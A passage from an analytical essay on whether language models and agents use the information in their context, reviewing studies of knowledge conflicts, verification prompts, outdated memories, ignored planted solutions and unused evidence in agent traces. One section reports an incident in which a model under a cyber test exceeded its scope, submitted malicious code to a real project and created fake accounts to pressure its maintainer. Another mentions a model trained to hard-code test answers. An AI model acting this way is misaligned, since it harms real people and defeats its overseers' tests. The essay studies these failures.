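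The size of α has nothing to do with whether the passage is reliable. If ordinary prompts shift models along the same direction for equally irrelevant reasons, a model may use one document and ignore another even though the evidence for both is the same. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found shifts of this kind in 31 models. Qwen3-14B's share of memorised answers differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question about a capital and an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course". The phrase might hint that the usual answer is wanted, but that is a weak reason for so large a change. In Pythia-2.8B, an older research model, placing 128 tokens of irrelevant text about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the false answer's share from 29% to 93%. The same text had the opposite effect in several newer models.

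### Why studies disagree about how often models follow documents

In a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time when a passage contradicted it. In a study published in 2024, Xie and colleagues found that models followed the contradicting passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that experiments like these have measured different situations, and divides them into three regimes:

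- The model sees a single document and a question. What matters most is how coherent the document is.
- The model's trained answer is also in play, for instance because the model has just given it. What matters most is how well the model knows the fact.
- The task settles which source should win, as in "based on this document" or "use your own knowledge". The instruction matters most.

On this account, the 2021 and 2024 studies both belong to the first regime but differ in the quality of their documents. Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in an existing passage, so the surrounding details still pointed to the original answer. Xie and colleagues used passages written to support the false answer.

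Jeripity Venkata tested the regimes with 450 questions, mostly about who directed or wrote something, and a one-sentence false document for each. The instruction to use the model's own knowledge covered 100 of the questions. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer:

| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
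| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, all five models did so almost every time. Changing the instructions therefore moved GPT-5.5 from almost always deferring to a false sentence to almost always resisting the same sentence.

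Once a model had given its own answer, how well it knew the fact also affected how often it switched to a false one. GPT-5.5 switched for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of the most famous ones. It makes sense to switch less often on famous subjects, since a reader should need more persuading to give up a well-established belief, but 71% is a high rate for abandoning well-known facts because of one unsourced sentence.

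The framework is more convincing about instructions than about the other two regimes. In the two-turn test, the prompt also announced that a new source disagreed, so the drop may come partly from that warning. The models also often didn't know the answer. Without a document, GPT-5.5 got 62.0% right and DeepSeek V3 got 39.6%. Jeripity Venkata never varied the coherence of the documents, although coherence is supposed to explain the gap between the 2021 and 2024 studies. When Fouilhé and colleagues varied it, a coherent passage made the false answer more likely in all 31 of their models, but the median increase in its probability was 0.19, well short of the gap between the older studies. Changes in the models over those three years may explain some of that gap.

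Invented documents may also make models look more resistant to information in their context than they are in normal use. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that her group compared artificial test passages with documents retrieved by a search. Models resisted the retrieved documents less often, and knowledge conflicts were rare in them.

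### FutureBench

Developers often try to protect a model from bad documents by telling it to check them first. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested whether this works, using 3,629 questions about dated news events. Of these, 1,827 concerned events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the reported knowledge cutoffs of the five models tested on them. The other 1,802 concerned events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models in the study. OpenAI released the newest of these models, GPT-5.1, in November 2025.

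Each model first answered every question without a passage, which showed what it already knew. It then answered with each of three passages of similar length, all written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A true passage supported the correct answer, a false passage supported a planted wrong one, and an insufficient passage left the question open. One question asked whom Joe Biden chose in December 2020 to lead the US health department. The correct answer is Xavier Becerra, and the false passage named Julian Castro.

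Of the two main prompts, Baseline instructed the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if they conflicted, to give the answer it believed correct. Verify instructed it to check whether the passage was sufficient, consistent, relevant and trustworthy, to base its decision primarily on the passage, and to reply "NOT_SUPPORTED" if the passage failed the check. Given the same false passage for the health department question, OpenAI's o4-mini answered "Becerra" under Baseline and "Castro" under Verify.

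On the older events, the results were:

| Model | Correct with no passage | Correct with true passage, Baseline | Correct with true passage, Verify | Misled by false passage, Baseline | Misled by false passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0% | 77.4% | 55.9% | 79.9% | 86.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.5% | 82.9% | 65.0% | 80.8% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.8% | 84.2% | 65.8% | 82.1% | 91.6% |
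| o4-mini | 62.4% | 85.8% | 64.2% | 33.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.9% | 92.3% | 62.5% | 42.7% | 74.8% |

Checking made every model worse on both counts. The false passages misled them more often, and the true passages helped them less.

The models knew little about the newer events beforehand, getting between 1.3% and 10.0% right without a passage. Verify made Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 less likely to adopt the false answer, mostly because they abstained more. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which adopted over 91% of the false answers with or without it. Only o4-mini adopted more false answers with Verify, rising from 80.5% to 94.2%.

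To find out whether the check or the priority rule was responsible, Lai and Huang tried a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check. On 902 of the newer questions, this prompt misled all five models tested more often than Baseline did. Adding the check lowered the rate, by 17.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick but only 1.8 for o4-mini. The priority rule therefore seems to be mainly responsible, though the prompts also differed in wording.

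A prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to give priority to its own knowledge worked much better on the older events. Under Verify, GPT-5.1 had changed 552 correct answers to the planted false ones, and the warning restored 546 of the correct answers. With true passages, the accuracy of all five models stayed within a point of Baseline. But the warning can reduce accuracy when a model's knowledge is out of date. On the 902 newer questions, it lowered o4-mini's accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

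The passages were all in English. They had no named source, so the models couldn't identify who had written them. Gemini also graded the answers about the passages it had written, and no person checked the grades. In a sample of 200 answers, a second model's grades matched Gemini's 92% of the time.

### Non-uptake or obedience?

GPT-5.1's results with true passages are the most relevant to the norm of uptake, because the model mostly abstained rather than giving false answers. Under Verify, it lost 550 answers that had been correct under Baseline, and 536 of those became "NOT_SUPPORTED". Its accuracy fell to 62.5%, below the 77.9% it achieved with no passage. At first sight, this looks like a thinker suspending judgment despite having good evidence for a true answer and already knowing it.

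However, Verify required the reply "NOT_SUPPORTED" whenever the passage was inadequate, even if the model knew the answer, so the reply doesn't mean that the model has no view. A pupil who knows when a battle took place can truthfully report that the assigned page doesn't give the date. If GPT-5.1 was doing the same, it followed an instruction about what to say, and there was no failure of uptake.

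*FutureBench*'s own figures suggest that this explains most of the silence. Under Verify, the five models' accuracy with true passages falls in a fairly narrow band, from 55.9% to 65.8%, although their knowledge differs widely. Under Baseline, accuracy rises in exactly the order of what they knew without a passage. That is what we would expect if many of the "true" passages didn't settle the question and the models filled the gap from training. Suppose a share s of the passages is enough to answer from, and a model knows a share k of the answers anyway. Its accuracy under Baseline should then be about

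s + (1 − s)k.

With s set to 0.627, the average accuracy under Verify, the formula gives 91.8% for GPT-5.1, which scored 92.3%. It is also within a point for the other four models. So perhaps a third of the passages were too weak to answer from, and the models were right to report that. Lai and Huang's automatic check confirmed only that each true passage contained the answer, and they acknowledge that a passage can contain an answer without supporting it.

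This excuse is weaker for the newer events. GPT-5.1 got only 4.6% of those right without a passage but 86.9% with a true passage under Baseline, so the passages must have supplied nearly all of the answers. Under Verify, its accuracy fell to 78.0%, and 162 correct answers changed to "NOT_SUPPORTED". In those cases, the model had usually shown that it could get the answer from the passage, but then answered that the passage didn't support one. That looks more like the unjustified suspension that Simion criticises. However, Verify may have set a stricter standard of proof, and GPT-5.1 may have applied it correctly.

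Verify also made GPT-5.1 accept the false passage and reject the true one on 186 older questions that it had answered correctly under Baseline with either passage. A fluent false story can be relevant, consistent and sufficient, so it passes most of the tests that Verify lists. GPT-5.1 could recognize such a story as false only by using its own knowledge. The prompt allowed it to use that knowledge to spot "obvious contradictions", but it didn't do so in these cases.

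Obedience alone doesn't explain how models treat the false passages, either. Lai and Huang selected 31 newer questions on which Verify had made o4-mini replace a correct answer with a false one. They asked the model to state what it knew, compare that with the passage and then answer. It gave the false answer in 27 cases, and its responses neither mentioned its earlier answer nor flagged a conflict. A model that was only following instructions about its final answer should have been able to report what it knew when asked. The passage seems to have affected what the model could report, or at least what it did report.

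*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a purer case of obedience. Its model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages. When it had to answer only from the context and received three true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages, but replied that it didn't have enough information when given the passages a search had actually retrieved. It would be odd to accuse the model of neglecting evidence, since the instruction ruled out the only evidence it had.

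A researcher could separate the two explanations by asking for two answers each time, one on what the passage supports and one on what the model thinks is true. If GPT-5.1 left the first blank and got the second right, it would have done nothing wrong epistemically. If it left both blank after a passage that settles the question, following instructions would no longer excuse the failure.

### When the passage is sufficient and the model still errs

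*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines when a passage settles a question. A context is sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient, because Paris could be the one in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient.

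Sufficient context, as Joren and colleagues define it, is a weaker standard than the sufficient and undefeated evidence in Simion's duty. A context can be sufficient even if it contains a wrong answer, and Joren and colleagues don't consider whether the reader has other reasons to doubt it. But if the context offers several plausible answers, it is sufficient only if it also helps the reader distinguish between them.

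Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled contexts as sufficient or not, after agreeing with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Models from 2024 then answered three sets of questions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did well when the context was sufficient, but still made a noticeable number of errors, and usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller models often erred or abstained.

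Not all of these errors count as ignoring the passage. Sometimes the model followed the passage, but the official answer was different. In other cases the passage contained every fact the model needed, but the model failed to combine them or got the arithmetic wrong. Only these latter cases are failures to draw the conclusion the evidence supports. Joren and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of a substantial number of errors.

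Adding passages also made models more likely to answer, whether or not the passages helped. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages and on 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Models answered between 35% and 62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient, partly from training and partly by luck on questions with few possible answers. Neither a correct answer nor an error therefore shows whether a model used its passage.

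Joren and colleagues studied only question answering, and they note that summarization may differ. One difference is that readers can see when a model declines to answer. If GPT-5.1 replies "NOT_SUPPORTED", the surgeon knows to look elsewhere, but a summary that omits an allergy looks the same as one for a patient who has none. In the GPT-4 summaries that Kahl and colleagues studied, physicians commented on missing information far more often than on invented or erroneous information. Their comments probably understate the omissions, since a reader can notice a false sentence on the page but has to know the record to notice a missing one.

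### Facts that later change

A conversation or a set of notes can contain a fact and, later, its correction. The model then has to use the correction instead of the original.

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) isolated this problem with invented office tasks, such as booking a meeting room. In 150 scenarios, the prompt contained the current room from a calendar and an outdated stored note naming a different room. They tested four sizes of Qwen3. When the note was plainly old, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) followed it 19% of the time. The three larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, essentially never did.

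The researchers then made the old note look more current, for instance by giving it a later date. In the strongest version, the 8-billion-parameter model followed the note every time, and the smallest model did so 63% of the time. Dating the note just one day later than the calendar entry caused most of the effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers restored the label marking it as a note.

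Hu and Ramachandran's description of this as excessive trust in old information is only partly fair. If a calendar entry from Monday gives Room B and a note from Tuesday gives Room A, most people would conclude that the meeting had moved. A separate test showed that the larger models read the dates correctly. They used the date to draw a reasonable conclusion, which was wrong because the researchers had falsified the date. The smallest model's 19% is better evidence of a failure to use information in the context, because nothing in the prompt favoured the old note.

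In another 150 scenarios, the prompt contained only the outdated value, and all four models followed it at least 92% of the time. They were not ignoring a correction, because the prompt didn't contain one. Harder tests, however, suggest that outdated facts are a problem. Hu and Ramachandran cite STALE, a 2026 benchmark of 400 scenarios in which later information invalidates a stored memory. The best model scored 55.2%.

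Models may also be most resistant to correction on facts that change regularly, where corrections matter most. In tests that Augenstein describes, false documents easily changed models' answers about facts that never change, while facts that change regularly were harder to update. A sensible reader would do the opposite, because a new document about who holds an office is much more likely to be right than a new document about where someone was born. Jeripity Venkata found no such pattern, but nearly all of the 450 questions in that study concerned stable facts, and it measured change by how often people had edited a subject's whole database entry.

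### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but no harm resulted.

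AISI replayed the scenario in simulation for an investigation published that October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). In some replays, the researchers told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. This did not lower the attack rate, even though the information was highly relevant to a model that was supposed to stay within the test.

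*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The information was therefore available to the model by the test of asking directly, and the failure occurred somewhere between encoding the fact and acting on it.

One explanation is that the model considered the statement and rejected it. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 frequently concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. This was true in the replays, because the researchers had made the people up. But it was false in the original incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues judged the model's reasons for it invalid. Rejecting a statement for bad reasons isn't justified even when the conclusion happens to be true, so on this explanation the model did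 breach an epistemic norm.

Alternatively, the model may have accepted that the person was real and attacked anyway. That would be a serious moral or practical failure, but not an epistemic one. The attack rate would be the same under either explanation, so it can't distinguish them. The model's direct answers fit the second explanation, while its written reasoning fits the first. But that reasoning may not be reliable, because a model that was going to attack anyway could still produce an argument that nobody real would get hurt.

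## Tool outputs and other observations by agents

During the AISI test, Mythos 5 was working as an agent, which is a model that repeatedly acts and reads the result. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the prompts, runs the tools and keeps the history. Each result enters the context as a tool output, so a long task can fill the context with command results, file listings and search hits.

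Agents often come across useful information that nobody asked them about. For example, an agent looking for a patient's blood tests might list the files in a folder and see one named "allergy_alert.txt". Its task doesn't mention allergies, so it has to notice for itself that the file matters, whereas a surgeon's question about antibiotics would point it towards the allergy note.

### Planted solutions

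Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice such things in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by leaving the complete solution to each task where the agent would probably find it. They used three existing sets of tasks. Terminal-Bench consists of jobs done by typing commands into a terminal, SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs to repair, and AppWorld consists of errands such as sending messages through simulated apps. For the first two, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, they added a command described in its help text with the words "returns the complete solution to this task".

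They measured seeing the solution separately from using it. An agent saw the solution if the file name or the command appeared in a tool output, and used it if any of its own commands referred to it, so just opening the file counted as use. Each agent attempted each task ten times. If c of n attempts used the solution, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts did so is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

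where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For a single attempt, this is just c/n. The table gives the single-attempt averages for three models, with the share of runs that saw the solution followed by the share that used it:

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 81.2% / 37.1% | 98.2% / 17.4% | 97.5% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% / 49.9% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.3% |
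| Command A Reasoning (Cohere), trained further on terminal tasks | 79.7% / 50.3% | 93.9% / 14.8% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

The most extreme result for gpt-oss-120b was on AppWorld, where the notice appeared in its context in 97.54% of runs and it acted on the notice in 0.53%. The model failed 57% of the tasks, so being able to do without the command doesn't explain why it ignored it.

On Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and the Command A model used the solution in about 63% of the runs in which they saw it, so Engländer and colleagues' conclusion that agents ignore the solutions they find in most runs doesn't hold for every model. Whether a model used the solution also depended heavily on chance. Over ten attempts, gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once on 82.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, so it often used the solution in one run and ignored it in another.

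The agents also had different kinds of information in their context. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, it was often only a file name in a folder listing. An agent that never opened the file had failed to look further, which is a different fault from ignoring a fact it already had. On AppWorld, the help text stated what the command did, yet agents used this information least often. A more explicit file name did not raise the use rate on SWE-Bench either, where it was 7.0% for "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md" and 8.4% for "SOLUTION.sh".

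The prompts partly explain why Terminal-Bench had the highest rates. Its prompt required agents to investigate every file they discovered before starting the task, so an agent that left the solution unopened was also disobeying an instruction. AppWorld's prompt only required agents to consult the help text for the available commands, and they did.

### Prompts, reasoning and tools

Without instructions to explore, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23.1% of Terminal-Bench runs. Telling it to explore first raised the rate to 29.3%, and also encouraging it to be curious raised the rate only to 30.1%. Ordering it to investigate every file produced the 37.1% in the table.

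More reasoning also helped on Terminal-Bench. The model used the solution in 11.1% of runs at the low reasoning setting, 27.9% at medium and 37.1% at high. Better exploration explains only part of this increase, because the model also used a larger share of the solutions it saw, rising from 18% to 37% to 46%. On AppWorld, use stayed near zero at every setting.

Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool, in addition to the command line, made them less likely to use the solution. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's rate fell from 16.0% to 8.4% in the SWE-agent scaffold and from 17.4% to 11.3% in Terminus, so the paper's claim that removing the editor "roughly doubles" use fits only SWE-agent. The editor also helped agents repair more bugs while making them less curious. This conflicts with another of the paper's claims, that whatever makes agents more curious also makes them better at their ordinary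 tasks, although that claim holds for the prompts.

### Training without surprises

Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents learn from their training examples to overlook unexpected information. In a typical example, an expert runs a command to find something out, the result fits the plan, and the expert carries on. The environment never returns anything unexpected that matters, so the model learns to look for particular information and act on that alone. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success, could then entrench the habit.

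They tested part of this idea by training copies of Command A on different tasks. A copy trained on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2% of AppWorld problems in a single attempt, compared with 34.5% for a copy trained on a broader range of terminal tasks. But it used the planted solution less often, in 3.7% of runs compared with 6.3%. It also gained less from repeated attempts. In ten attempts, it solved about 66% of the problems at least once, while the broadly trained copy solved 69%.

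On SWE-Bench, by contrast, a copy trained on bug repair used the solution in 21.5% of runs, more than the 14.8% for the copy trained on terminal tasks, though this result comes from a single training run. Practice on familiar tasks therefore doesn't always make agents less observant. The choice of training data may also have contributed to the AppWorld result. For each task, the researchers kept only the shortest successful run, which would tend to exclude runs in which the agent stopped to look at something unexpected.

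The researchers also tried to train the habit away, using examples in which the agent took curious first steps, files disappeared and came back, or the agent had to recover from misleading steps inserted into its history. None of these increased use of the solutions. If a lack of surprises were the whole cause, adding some should have helped at least a little. But a small amount of extra training may not undo a habit learned over a much longer period, so the explanation remains plausible but unproven.

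### Suspicion, scruples or inability

Engländer and colleagues checked whether agents noticed the solutions but deliberately left them alone, for instance because a file called "solution.sh" could be a trap. They had GLM-4.7 read what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 itself wrote in the three turns after each time a solution appeared, in runs that never used the solution. GLM-4.7 found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. On SWE-Bench, the agents' reasoning didn't mention the solution at all in over 96% of these runs. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning left it out in only 50% and mentioned it without following it up in another 44.6%, so the paper's statement that the reasoning does not mention the solution at all is too strong.

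A more worrying possibility is that the agents thought using the solution would be cheating. The judge had no category for this, and the closest one, a stated preference for solving the task independently, accounted for only 0.2% to 4.9% of the unused solutions. But a model trained not to exploit leaked answers might avoid them without saying so, and a judge that reads only the written reasoning would miss that.

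Another experiment gives better evidence against scruples as the explanation. When gpt-oss-120b first saw the file on Terminal-Bench, the researchers inserted a message in which they asked it to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant. They didn't tell it that using the file was allowed, yet its use of the file rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. An agent with scruples would have had little reason to change its mind, so in many runs the problem was probably inattention. Nobody ran this experiment on AppWorld, where the gap was largest, so scruples remain a possible explanation there.

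The agents might also have been unable to use the solutions. The appendix tests this for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench:

| What the agent received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No solution | 44.5% |
| Solution file in the folder | 55.9% |
| Solution file, with a message to reflect on seeing it | 60.0% |
| Solution written into the agent's first thought | 61.7% |
| Solution written into the task prompt | 76.3% |
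| Solution file, with instructions to run it | 81.7% |

The model could clearly use many of the solutions when they were in its prompt. Strangely, the same solutions helped far less when they appeared in its first thought, even though they were in the context in full there too. A solution's presence in the context therefore didn't ensure that the model used it. Perhaps the model gives more weight to what a user tells it than to what looks like its own tentative idea.

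These experiments still don't show what the agents believed. An agent on AppWorld could believe that the command returns the solution and not run it, which would be a poor choice of action rather than a failure to form the belief. Asking the agent what the command does, right after it reads the help text, would help to distinguish the two.

### Unused results in scientific work

Planted solutions are unusual, and an agent doing research mostly sees results it requested. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handle such results. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for instance to identify the ions in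 a solution.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then turned the records, or traces, of a sample of runs into graphs. It labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on, and drew arrows between steps where one informed or tested another. The researchers use the term "evidence non-uptake" for cases where an agent obtains a result and goes on without incorporating it, so that no arrow leads from the result to a later judgment or hypothesis. They found it in 68% of traces. The rate was 82% in procedural domains, 66% in planning chemical syntheses and 60% in hypothesis-driven domains. Agents changed a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of traces.

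It would be a mistake to read the 68% as the share of evidence that agents ignore. One unlinked result appears to be enough to mark a whole trace. If an agent left each result unused with probability p, independently of the others, a trace with n results would contain at least one unused result with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.05 and n = 22, this is already 68%. Longer traces are therefore more likely to count as failures, which may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer and the heaviest user of tools, had a rate of 81% while gpt-oss-120b had 35%. (GPT-4o's rate was 77%. The appendix gives these figures in a table, but its text gives 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o.)

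The labelling rules also make evidence more likely to count as unused. The labelling model could draw an arrow only where the text explicitly supported one, and it was told to leave out any arrow it was unsure about. The rules did not allow an arrow directly from a piece of evidence to the next test. If a search returns a crystal structure and the agent immediately loads it into a simulation, the agent has used the result. But the result would count as unused unless the agent also wrote a comment that the labelling model linked to it. This could well be why the rate was highest in procedural domains, where agents often pass one tool's output straight to the next.

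Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels they checked in a sample of 25 traces. This is better evidence that the arrows the model drew are correct than that it didn't miss any, and non-uptake is defined by the absence of an arrow.

In the paper's own example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂, and a tool returned 20 candidates, including the right one. The agent commented on the list twice and decided to focus on candidates with a methyl ester group. It then tested methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, which has only 16 carbon atoms and so could not have been on the list. The list seems to have influenced the agent's search, but the agent used it badly.

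Another trace shows a clearer fault. The same model proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had one from three. The agent concluded that the molecule wasn't an isopropyl ester, but a few steps later it dismissed the mismatch as a simulation error and submitted the isopropyl ester. It used the evidence in its reasoning and then overrode it for a weak reason, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on the analyst whose statistics it had called suspicious.

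Agents can also notice evidence without seeing what it suggests. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained hidden behaviours into models and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 agents to discover them. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. A tool revealed internal features related to competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

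Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determines whether an agent succeeds at a task. They measured each model's reasoning ability with separate questions and included it in a statistical model with the scaffold, the task and other factors. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. These figures do not show that scaffolds have little effect on non-uptake, which the statistical model did not measure. They labelled traces from only one of their two scaffolds, and both scaffolds were simple. The tests with planted solutions suggest that the tools an agent has can matter a good deal.

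### Results that only confirm the plan

An agent that passes over a result may not be at fault. Agents receive many notices that a file has been saved or a program has finished, and a sensible person wouldn't stop to reflect on each one.

Suppose an agent is 95% confident that a step in its plan has worked. The software reports success 99% of the time when the step has worked and 2% of the time when it hasn't. Otherwise it reports an error. A success message should raise the agent's confidence to about 99.9%, while an error should lower it to about 16%. Under the squared-error measure used earlier for the racegoer, ignoring the error message adds 0.62 to the expected error, compared with 0.002 for ignoring the success message.

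Simion's Duty to Believe leads to a similar conclusion, since an agent that already believes the step worked has the belief the success message supports. The malfunction principle is stricter because it requires that the agent's process for learning from tool outputs can produce that belief. If the agent would have carried on just as confidently after an error message, that process is faulty, even if every message the agent receives reports success.

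The lack of comment in the trace isn't enough to distinguish this agent from one that read the success message and had nothing to add. We could tell them apart by replacing that message with an error, like the swap of the amoxicillin leaflet. Ríos-García and colleagues' figures don't separate the two cases, so we can't infer much from the 82% in procedural domains about how many epistemic faults there were.

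The 60% in hypothesis-driven domains is harder to excuse. A result that fits the agent's favoured molecule may fit another even better, and the agent won't find out if it treats the result as routine confirmation.

### Answering from the wrong file

Scaffolds often save long tool outputs to a file, which the agent can choose to open, instead of putting them in the context. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, studied how this affects accuracy, using a geochemistry simulator and 158 multiple-choice questions. When given a table of contents instead of the simulator's report, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs. They usually read a second file, which they had told the simulator to produce and which gave the same results to more decimal places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in only about a tenth of runs.

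In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and GPT-5.1's own file gave 2.75065. The model cut off the extra digits and chose 2.750, which was wrong.

Because the simulator always gives the same output for the same input, the researchers could rerun every simulation and work out where each answer went wrong. They asked whether the agent had computed the right value, whether that value had then reached its context, and whether the agent had gone on to choose it. For GPT-5.2, the figures were:

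| Stage | Report in the context | Report in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Computed the right value | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| Saw it, having computed it | 96.6% | 90.7% |
| Chose it, having seen it | 95.3% | 82.4% |

GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often whether the report was in its context or in a file, and most of the lost accuracy came from the last two stages. In a further test, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued from that point both ways. It answered 71.2% of questions correctly with the report in its context and 61.8% with the report in a file.

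This is only partly a case of ignoring available information. An unopened report isn't in the context, and the agent's own file held a more precise version of the same number. A person who knows that the pH is 2.75065 doesn't need to read that it is 2.751. The agent's mistake was rounding the number wrongly, which mattered so much because the answer options often differed only in the last digit.

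But the agents also failed to use an instruction. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to round to the nearest value and not to truncate, but they still chose the truncated value in 31 of the 44 runs where it matched a wrong option. The instruction was in the context and the task was easy, so this is a fairly clear failure to apply it. Telling the agents to answer from the report worked much better. They nearly always opened it, and once they had seen the right value they chose it about 99% of the time.

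### Acting before the evidence is in

An agent can also go wrong by acting before it has the evidence it needs. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In one example, an agent must refund a duplicate charge, but first it has to establish that this particular charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. A program checked the record of each run to see whether the agent had obtained every required fact before it acted, so an agent that refunded the right charge without establishing both facts failed.

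The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than those in the other experiments. In tasks that called for a single action, these two acted before the evidence was complete in 38.8% to 50.4% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the scaffold. When they waited for all the evidence, they succeeded at least 95% of the time. In tasks where the right course was to investigate and then do nothing, they also stopped investigating too early in 29.7% to 37.1% of runs.

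An agent that refunds a charge without checking it doesn't breach the norm of uptake, because the missing facts were never in its context. If the agent believes the charge is a duplicate, however, it breaches the negative norm against believing things on insufficient evidence.

A follow-up experiment by Lin and colleagues comes closer to a case of non-uptake. They made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and tested three other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, which still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent also called the tool that should have returned the record. If the call came first, the agent acted even though its context showed that the record was missing, but the researchers caution that they did not establish the order.

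Next, they had the requester say that somebody had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The agents then acted much less often. DeepSeek acted in 6 of the 43 cases, down from 23, GLM in 10, down from 20, and Qwen in 6, down from 23. A claim that conflicts with a tool output may be easier to notice than a gap in the evidence, just as the models that graded clinical notes detected false additions more easily than omissions. A general warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect.

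### The newest models

The planted-solution results come from models that are now well behind the best. Newer models may do better, since more reasoning helped on two of the three sets of tasks.

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested newer models on tasks from its own work, but the results bear only indirectly on this question. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that these tasks require models to gather context and use tools. In their October results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65%. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six models covered fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

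Some of these failures could involve agents not using information in their context, but the scores are based on the finished work. A report that leaves out an important result looks the same whether the agent never opened the relevant file or read it and ignored the result.

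## The comparison with human perception

A model that ignores a sentence in its context can be compared to Alice, who looks straight at a table and forms no belief about it. Light from the table reaches Alice's eyes, just as the nurse's note enters the model's computation. Alice can recognise tables, and the model can answer questions about penicillin. Neither has to search for the information. If Alice fails epistemically, and there is no important difference between her and the model, then the model fails too.

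Psychologists have been running laboratory experiments for about fifty years in which people, like Alice, miss what is in front of them. Nearly all of these people, however, are busy with something else at the time.

### Missing the gorilla

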